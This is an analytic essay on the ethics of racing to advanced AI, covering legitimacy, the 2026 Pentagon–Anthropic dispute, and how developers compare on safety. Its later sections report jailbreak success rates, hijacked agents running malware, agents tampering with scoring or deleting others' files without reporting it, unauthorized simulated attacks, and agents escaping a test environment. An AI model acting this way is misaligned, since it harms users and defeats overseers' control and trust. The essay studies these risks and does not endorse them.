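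If B is also a company, the same deduction lowers the value of A's victory to 0.7 and of B's to 0.2. That makes v about 0.29 and raises the limit to 15 points. Racing looks better because both victories are now closer in value to extinction, so there is less to lose by risking extinction. Someone who thinks every likely winner would be illegitimate therefore can't simply count that as another argument against racing.

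Someone could instead treat legitimacy as a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. On this view, the company must not take over the world even if it would govern superbly. Constraints normally bind a person's own conduct, so a police officer may not torture one suspect even to stop two colleagues from torturing others. Likewise, the company can't excuse its takeover by pointing out that a worse company would otherwise take over.

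A constraint of this kind still allows some racing. A government could try to be first in order to protect itself, while promising not to rule anyone else. But self-defense is worth less than control of the future, so it justifies less added risk, and the government would have to keep its promise once it could easily break it.

Racing also affects people before anyone wins. If it adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected toll is 400 million deaths among the eight billion people alive, hardly any of whom agreed to the risk. A strict constraint against imposing such risks without consent might forbid racing. Yet holding back may make the same people more likely to live under B, and they didn't agree to that either. Anyone who relies on the constraint has to explain why creating a danger is worse than failing to prevent one.

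### Who chose to build it

Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy* (2024), object that a few people at very few companies are choosing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a choice that will affect everyone. AGI here means AI at least as good as the median human at any cognitive task. Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, not just which guardrails to put around it. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

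Some AI companies have asked the public for advice. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but deny that it amounts to democratic control, because the companies still set the agenda and decide where to accept advice. They expect that investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will set its agenda. They would add a well-funded public project that answers only to the public interest.

They call development by companies alone "self-evidently undemocratic", which is too hasty. Nobody voted on the car or the internet either, and legislatures can pass laws against what AI companies are doing. But voters could regulate cars after seeing their effects. People who race because they think the first advanced AI will settle everything can't use this comparison, since on their view there may be no later chance to regulate.

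Lazar and Pascal also argue that AGI could end democracy even if it stays fully under control. If it is better than people at writing and enforcing rules, clubs, agencies and governments will be tempted to let it do so, and later to let it choose their priorities. People are poor at supervising systems that usually work, so human supervision would soon become a formality. This is a prediction, and a country could decide to delegate less. A race makes that harder, because a government that waits for human approval may fall behind one that doesn't.

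Karpf makes a related objection to Amodei's plan for slowing down, which would place outside evaluators inside each AI company. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Bank examiners have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would either earn far less than the people they were checking and eventually apply to join them, or draw large salaries from the company's own backers. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

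Amodei wants this kind of evaluation to become mandatory, so their positions are closer than Karpf suggests. But Karpf's objection applies even to the most careful company in the race, because if its directors are wrong about something, someone outside the company needs the power to stop them.

### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that they don't want to rush AI development. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. In that survey, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven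 safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and about 5% favored fast, unregulated development.

These results are weaker evidence against racing than they look. Gallup's question didn't mention a rival, and people might answer differently if slowing down meant China would reach advanced AI first. The institute asked about proof of safety, which is hard to oppose in a survey. Still, the results offer little support for a politician who says the American people want to win at any cost.

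The institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The public support condition makes legitimacy a separate requirement from safety, since the ban would still cover a safe superintelligence that the public didn't want.

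The statement doesn't say which public has to agree. If 70% of Americans and 20% of everyone else supported building superintelligence, an American company might consider the condition met, but most of the world would not.

### Countries outside the race

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave nearly everyone out. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the race already excludes other governments. American developers keep their most advanced systems private, which makes it harder for foreign governments, including American allies, to tell how close anyone is to advanced AI. American export controls also drew Japan and the Netherlands into the race against their will. Britain began talks on common safety rules in 2023, and the essay warns that American policy could cause those talks to fail.

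One could reply that asking the whole world for permission would give dictators a say over democracies. This is a serious problem for the widely agreed body imagined earlier, because a body made up of governments represents people only as well as those governments do. If the Chinese government signed a treaty, for example, that wouldn't show that Chinese people accepted it.

But other countries could have some protection without a world parliament. A leading country could let them inspect its largest AI projects, or promise not to use its AI on their territory without their consent. Such promises would mean more if other countries could enforce them. The Netherlands makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, which gives it some power to hold a leading country to its word. Most African countries have no comparable power, so their citizens would have to rely on the winner's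 goodwill.

### How racing can weaken a democracy

*The Manhattan Trap* warns that the few people in charge of a decisive AI could use it against their own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to join a coup, and a head of state could demand that the AI obey him personally. A developer could also hide a loyalty in an AI, which might pass it on to the systems it helps to build. Years later, an army could rely on drones that would change sides on command. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade while everyone else had weaker tools.

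Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. A race gives governments a respectable reason to skip these safeguards. Audits take time, and auditors might leak secrets. Every judge or member of Congress with access is another person a Chinese spy could recruit. Secrecy also keeps voters from objecting, because they don't know about the project.

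These losses can cancel the benefit of winning. In the earlier example, where American democracy has a 60% chance of surviving an American victory, racing can add up to 6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe before it stops being better than holding back. If the secrecy and concentrated power that come with racing cut that chance of survival to 50%, the limit falls to about 1.3 points. If they cut it to 30%, racing is no better than holding back even if it removes the entire 10% risk of catastrophe.

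### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought publicly over who should control a democracy's AI. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In late 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

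On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts.

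The race was part of the Pentagon's reasoning. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. The wish to beat a rival can thus become a reason to remove limits at home, though this doesn't show that the Pentagon planned either of the uses Anthropic had banned.

Both sides could claim to be defending democracy. Lawfare reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" because Congress makes the laws and a company shouldn't add its own. Nobody elected Amodei, but Anthropic was declining to sell something, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

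Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects that the Pentagon and Anthropic were settling these rules by ad hoc haggling. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would require congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This is the better answer by the legitimacy standard because voters can remove members of Congress.

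The courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memo, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI. Lin noted that Hegseth had been ready to declare the company essential to national security only days before calling it a threat.

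Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority worried that overly constrained AI might shut down during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The judges read a 2018 procurement law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. They thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law in the San Francisco case, so both rulings stand.

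Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon by arguing that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Lin agreed it may do, but a poor reason to ban contractors from buying Claude for non-military work.

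The dispute also shows how slowly the courts can settle such questions. Lin issued a temporary order in Anthropic's favor on March 26, within a month of the ban. But in April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, citing "an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, nearly nine months after the designation, and a government with a six-month lead in advanced AI could have used that lead by then.

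Anthropic's refusal did little to stop the Pentagon because OpenAI was available. If one company were far ahead of all others, its refusal would be a veto over an elected government. If the government seized that company's AI, the president would control it with no supplier left to object. A race with a single winner would make this dispute much harder to settle well.

### Whether legitimacy is a luxury

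A supporter of racing could reply that concerns about the right to rule must give way when the alternative is permanent tyranny. An opinion piece for Fox News comes close to this argument: "Strategic competition does not pause while we litigate contract language." Democracies have set aside normal rules in emergencies before and recovered. Britain postponed elections and detained people without trial during the Second World War, and in 1945 its voters removed Winston Churchill from office.

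Britain's recovery depended on conditions that an AI race may not provide. The war ended, but an AI race has no obvious endpoint. Churchill's government also needed millions of soldiers and workers, who would not have tolerated a dictatorship, and a government with advanced AI might not need them. The reply also assumes that losing the race would mean permanent tyranny, which is true only if the rival can turn its lead into lasting control.

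Many protections would also barely slow a country in the race. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans, for example, wouldn't delay a new model. The Fox News piece itself calls for Congress to forbid AI-enabled mass surveillance without strict constitutional safeguards.

The reply works in an extreme case. Suppose a rival is a month away from making its tyranny permanent, and only an illegitimate seizure of power can stop it. Someone who treats legitimacy as one good among others should probably accept the seizure, while someone who treats it as a constraint would refuse. But in practice, the people announcing that this moment had come would be the ones about to take power, and the evidence would probably be secret.

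## Safety competence and good values as separate reasons

People who say that the right actor should win usually claim both that this actor is less likely to lose control of its AI and that it would use the AI better if it kept control. Anthropic argues for an American lead on both grounds. It expects the Chinese Communist Party to use advanced AI for repression, and says that Chinese laboratories' safety practices lag behind American ones. Aschenbrenner also combines the two claims in *Situational Awareness*, where he warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and that democracies need a healthy lead to have any margin for error.

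A laboratory can have excellent engineers and a terrible owner, so claims about its safety competence and its values need different evidence. A good engineer could assess its safety competence from its test results, security and shutdown procedures, without knowing who would give the AI its orders. The claim about values depends on what those people want and how they have treated others when nobody could stop them.

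### Four kinds of winner

Carefulness and values can combine in four ways. In the table, r is the risk of catastrophe if the actor wins, and V is how good its success would be without a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative.

| Winner | Example | r | V | (1 − r) × V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, good values | A democracy whose legislature stops a project for six months after the AI deceives its testers | 10% | 1 | 0.90 |
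| Careful, worse values | A one-party state that keeps staff ready to shut down every large model, and uses the models to find dissidents | 10% | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Careless, good values | A company that wants to end disease and share the profits, and skips tests because patients are dying | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Careless, worse values | A general who seizes power with an untested AI and jails the engineers who warn him about it | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 |

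Almost everyone would choose the democracy and dread the general, so the disagreement is about the one-party state and the company. With these numbers, the one-party state comes out slightly ahead, at 0.54 to 0.50. The company moves ahead if V for the one-party state falls below about 0.56, because 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.50. Under the survival standard only r counts, so the one-party state is just as good a winner as the democracy.

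Ratios give a quick way to compare two such actors. The one-party state is 1.8 times as likely as the company to keep control (90% against 50%), while the company's success is about 1.7 times as good. The actor with the larger ratio is the better winner, which here is the state. Carefulness therefore matters much less when AI is fairly easy to control. If the risks of losing control were 1% and 5%, the careful actor would be only 1.04 times as likely to keep control, and it would need a V of about 0.96 to be the better winner.

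### Racing for the sake of survival

Under the basic break-even rule, someone who cares only about survival has no reason to race, because the rule assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins. If some rivals are safer than others, that person may have a reason to race.

Let r_A be the risk of catastrophe if A wins and r_B the risk if B wins, in a world where A holds back. The overall risk is p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B. If racing raised A's chance of winning from p to p′ and changed nothing else, it would lower the overall risk by (p′ − p)(r_B − r_A). But racing also adds risk. Call the addition a if A wins and b if B wins, since B may hurry too. Racing then makes survival more likely only if

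(p′ − p)(r_B − r_A) > p′a + (1 − p′)b

The right-hand side is the average risk that racing adds.

In the earlier example, racing raises A's chance of getting there first from 60% to 80%. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if A is first and 20% if B is. If A holds back, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%. If A races without becoming any less careful, it is 12%. Haste can therefore add up to 2 percentage points to the overall risk before racing stops helping. If haste affects only A, that limit is reached when A's own risk rises from 10% to 12.5%. If A's risk rises to 15%, the overall risk is 16%, which is higher than if A had held back.

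The same difference in safety matters less to people who also care about values. If B's success is half as good as A's, and racing adds the same risk whoever wins, the limit on that added risk is about 11.1 percentage points, up from 10 when both actors had a 10% risk. B's carelessness raises the limit only slightly because these people already valued B's victory much less.

The rule also counts against racing by an actor with good values but careless laboratories. If A's risk were 20% and B's 10%, A's racing would add 2 percentage points to the overall risk even if nobody skipped any tests.

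A safer actor can also share its competence with rivals, which is much harder to do with good values. If A taught B methods that cut B's risk from 20% to 10%, the overall risk in the example would fall from 14% to 10%. That is twice the largest reduction racing could bring, and it doesn't require A to hurry. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) favor joint safety research partly because it makes whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

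### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner answers the worry that racing makes an actor careless. He thinks that if America has a healthy lead, it can "cash in" part of that lead when the danger is greatest, by stopping to do extra safety work while its rivals are still behind.

Whether a country can use its lead for safety work depends on how it got the lead. A country that is six months ahead because it has more chips can use those months for testing and still finish first, but one that got ahead by skipping six months of tests would lose its lead by doing them later. Aschenbrenner could reply that delaying the tests is worthwhile, since six months of work on a nearly superhuman AI should teach researchers more than six months on a weaker one. That is probably true, but the people who skipped the early tests would then have to become cautious when they were closest to winning.

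Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

A race also reduces safety competence in other ways. It hinders cooperation between American and Chinese researchers and encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can find mistakes. It also tends to favor careless developers, because building AI without regard for safety is faster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but the same tendency applies among the companies that can.

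Even careful developers can fail as a group. They will disagree about whether a given system is safe, and the one that most underestimates the danger will launch first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. An actor may therefore be right about its own competence and still belong to a group that is much more likely than it is to make this mistake.

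Haste can also undermine the good values used to justify racing. *Against racing to AGI* warns that reckless development might lock in values that nobody had thought through, leaving a world that avoids disaster but is permanently worse than it could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill calls such a world a "mistopia".

### Which should come first

The usual argument for putting competence first is that an AI nobody controls won't serve anyone's values. If the company in the table loses control, its wish to end disease makes no difference. This is correct, and it is why r multiplies V instead of being subtracted from it. But multiplying them also means that if a winner's success would be worthless, perfect control of its AI is worthless too. The usual argument shows that a winner needs some competence, but not how much bad character a little more competence could make up for.

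People who put values first reply that safety competence would let a bad actor make tyranny permanent. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) explains why reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. A dictator who wants to use AI to rule forever needs a system that will reliably follow a long plan, and an AI with its own goals would not. Better control methods remove that obstacle. The paper that introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another model that follows written principles, acknowledges that the method would also make harmful systems easier to build. Sharing safety research with a repressive rival therefore makes a catastrophe from misaligned AI less likely but a successful dictatorship more likely.

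Whether that is a bad exchange depends on how the dictatorship compares with the catastrophe. If losing control of AI is worth 0 and life under the dictator is worth 0.2, the expected value is 0.18 when he has a 10% risk of losing control and 0.10 when he has a 50% risk, so we should want him to be careful. If his rule is worth −1, the expected values are −0.9 and −0.5, and we should hope that he is careless. If competence makes tyranny permanent, we therefore have more reason to fear the tyrant, but we should want him to be incompetent only if his success would be worse than losing control of AI.

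Someone could reach that conclusion without thinking tyranny is worse than extinction, if Davidson is right that an AI takeover might be better than a human one. If an escaped AI would produce a world worth 0.5 and the dictator would produce one worth 0.2, the expected value is 0.23 with the careful dictator and 0.35 with the careless one. Davidson's critics would rank the dictator's world above the escaped AI's, and *Against racing to AGI* suggests that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage.

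How much controlling an AI raises the risk of misuse also depends on the kind of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI could be aligned with everyone whose interests matter, which would leave no one for it to oppress. More modestly, an AI might share its builder's current goals but not follow him when they change. That would make it less useful to a ruler with a long plan, though the mismatch could itself become dangerous. Partly successful control could also lead to both misuse and takeover, if an AI obeyed a general long enough for him to win a coup and then escaped his control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving operators fine control over what the AI does.

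They are more hopeful about measures outside the laboratory. Slower competition, external risk assessments and legal liability would plausibly reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that someone uses a controlled AI to dominate others. People who put competence first and those who put values first can therefore both support easing the race, even if they disagree about who should win it.

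### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws a related contrast in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*. In his "competition" frame, the main question is who builds transformative AI first, because that government or company will make many of the crucial decisions. Someone who thinks this way might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or help speed up laboratories run by people with good judgement. In his "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building AI too fast, whoever does it. Someone with this view would try to build trust between the major powers and discourage investors from investing heavily in AI research.

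People in the caution frame care about what kind of transition the world goes through. Karnofsky ranks AI with its own goals as the worst kind. The next worst is a scramble in which countries with advanced technology try to outgrow or attack each other, which could leave one dictator in permanent control of a large part of the galaxy. A negotiated division of power would be better. The best would be for countries to cooperate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decided together what future they wanted.

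The competition and caution frames correspond only roughly to values and competence. Karnofsky puts the question of which government best understands the risks in the competition frame, because it is about who leads. So someone can adopt the competition frame for safety reasons alone, as the extended break-even rule allows. Someone in the caution frame might even favor moving fast for Aschenbrenner's reason, which is to gain a lead and then use it to be careful.

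Karnofsky gives both frames serious weight, but he expects people to overrate competition. Helping the good side beat the bad side is exciting and often lucrative, and people tend to be too confident about which side is good. Preventing careless engineering is less exciting, and AI with its own goals still sounds like science fiction to many people. This might explain why the case for racing sounds stronger than it is, though people who find racing exciting can still be right to race.

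He thinks the choice depends heavily on how hard AI is to align. In an informal survey he cites, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Estimates that far apart favor very different winners. For example, a careless actor with excellent values (V = 1) might be racing a careful actor whose risk is always half as large. If the careless actor's risk is 5%, the careful actor is the better winner only if its V is above about 0.97. If the careless actor's risk is 95%, the careful actor is better even with a V of 0.1. *Against racing to AGI* points out that nobody can get decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist, so governments will have to choose between the frames before they know.

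### A party that fears losing control

People who prefer a democratic winner usually assume that it would also be the more careful one. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, gave a reason to doubt this in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who oversees science and cybersecurity, had said at Davos that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks the Chinese Communist Party considers the brakes as important as the AI, because it is afraid that someone will use AI to take its power. He expects the Party to place people who can stop the AI in every government agency and company that uses it. He is "all but certain" that someone at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek can already pull the plug, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can.

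These remarks became the basis for an argument, published in June 2026, that we should fear a Chinese victory less. A party obsessed with keeping power should see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as it would an invading army. So the more controlling we think the Party is, the more we can trust it to stop a rogue AI. American officials are slower to interfere with private companies and might act only after a public outcry, by which time the AI could have escaped.

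If this is right, it could reverse the survival argument for an American victory. If the Party's vigilance keeps China's risk at 10% while America's is 20%, someone who cares only about survival should want China to win. Someone who also cares about values would compare 0.9v for a Chinese victory with 0.8 for an American one. They would still prefer an American victory unless v was above about 0.89.

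But the Party designed its controls to stop dissent, which is a different danger from an AI that resists shutdown. When Patel asked what would make someone shut an AI down, Shih's first example was one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could contain it. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have no reason to do that. It might write Party propaganda while copying itself onto other computers, and a team watching for dissent could easily miss it. Shih is also inferring what happens inside DeepSeek from what happens at internet companies, where such teams work to stop people from spreading forbidden content.

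Checks on a dangerous project also work only if someone reports the problem. An engineer in an authoritarian state who finds that a prized model is deceiving its testers may keep quiet or apply a superficial fix, as officials have often done with other bad news. China has punished people for publicly revealing real problems, so a worried engineer there would have to warn superiors in private and hope that they wanted to know. An American engineer who goes to a newspaper or to Congress can lose their job, but is much less likely to go to prison.

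Shih says China's leaders meet experts constantly and respect them more than some American leaders do. But interest groups know this and supply their own experts, so Xi can hear conflicting advice and have to rely on instinct. At other times the leaders believe the experts and overrule them anyway. During the pandemic, according to Shih, they accepted that American mRNA vaccines were better but allowed only Chinese vaccines on the market to help domestic drug companies. They could likewise overrule a warning about a dangerous model if its developer were a national champion.

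According to Shih, protecting the Party almost always outranks technical considerations, so if the leaders recognized an AI as a threat to their rule, they would probably shut it down whatever the cost to the economy. But if the AI ran the surveillance and censorship that kept them in power, shutting it down would look like the greater threat to the Party, and an engineer who recommended it might look like an enemy.

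## Evidence on how far developers differ in safety

The claim that the preferred winner is also the more careful one requires evidence about real developers. Nobody can measure r, the risk that a developer loses control of advanced AI, because advanced AI doesn't exist yet. But testers can measure how existing models behave and review what their developers publish. In 2026, several developers lost control of AI agents during testing.

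### Refusing harmful requests

Anthropic supports its claim that Chinese laboratories are less careful with two figures. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so the source of the figures matters. In its text, Anthropic doesn't name the study behind the first figure, so it is hard to know how American laboratories would do by the same standard.

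The jailbreak figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

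Anthropic quotes the comparison correctly, but all four American models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't cover Google, Meta or xAI. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, so the tests left out any extra filters in DeepSeek's own service. CAISI is not neutral, either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

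CAISI's newer *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more favorable to a Chinese developer. Testers gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, but an automated system that kept generating new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models.

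GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai published no safeguard or security results of its own, which fits Anthropic's complaint. GLM-5.2 is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so users can remove its refusals altogether.

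DeepSeek has not made the same progress. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*. The model blocked every direct harmful request, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

American companies differ just as sharply. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four American models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but the estimate was under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

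Refusal tests mainly measure whether a company can stop outsiders from misusing its model. A model that obeyed everyone would fail all of them, but the company might still control it easily. The tests are also some evidence of safety competence, because they measure whether trained behavior persists when users try to break it. A company that leaves a published jailbreak unfixed for a whole generation of models may be careless about other things too.

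### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Cheating is closer to loss of control, because an agent that cheats is pursuing its goal in a way its user didn't want. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to get the job done both count as cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

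| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

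The best and worst of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, are both American, and Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often. Rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even the company that made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave. The four open-weight models had cheating rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, all lower than Grok 4.7's.

With so few scenarios, the small differences are unreliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top could easily change. However, chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

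Rankings also depend on the test. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting them. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the table's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made unauthorized attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would try. OpenAI may have fixed this before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, or the two tests may measure different tendencies.

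Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such results should be taken seriously because the same habit could do more damage when the stakes are higher. Research that Anthropic published in August supports this argument. According to Faisal, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a bad sign, but a low one is only mildly reassuring, since a developer may have trained away the familiar kinds of cheating and missed others.

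### What companies publish

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' practices as well as their models. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The three companies that failed were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

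The three highest-ranked companies are all American, which supports part of Anthropic's case. But the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both ranked above xAI, so an American winner could be less careful than a Chinese one. The reviewers attribute the two Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts, and neither company has published a full safety framework. This matters even to someone who cares only about survival, because a company that does only what regulators require will miss any danger the regulators haven't thought of.

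Companies also score higher on the Index for disclosing more, so one that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing will get a poor grade, and one that publishes an impressive policy may do well for a time even if it ignores that policy. On existential safety, the part of the Index closest to r, no company got more than a C−, and most got a D or worse. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause if their AI became too dangerous. They don't think even Anthropic, which may be the most careful of the nine companies, is ready to control advanced AI.

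Chinese researchers study loss of control as well as the political content that worries their government. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluates models for strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers. The paper is evidence of expertise in China, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba acts on that expertise. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers now worry about safety but says their concern hasn't changed practice enough.

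### Agents that escaped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

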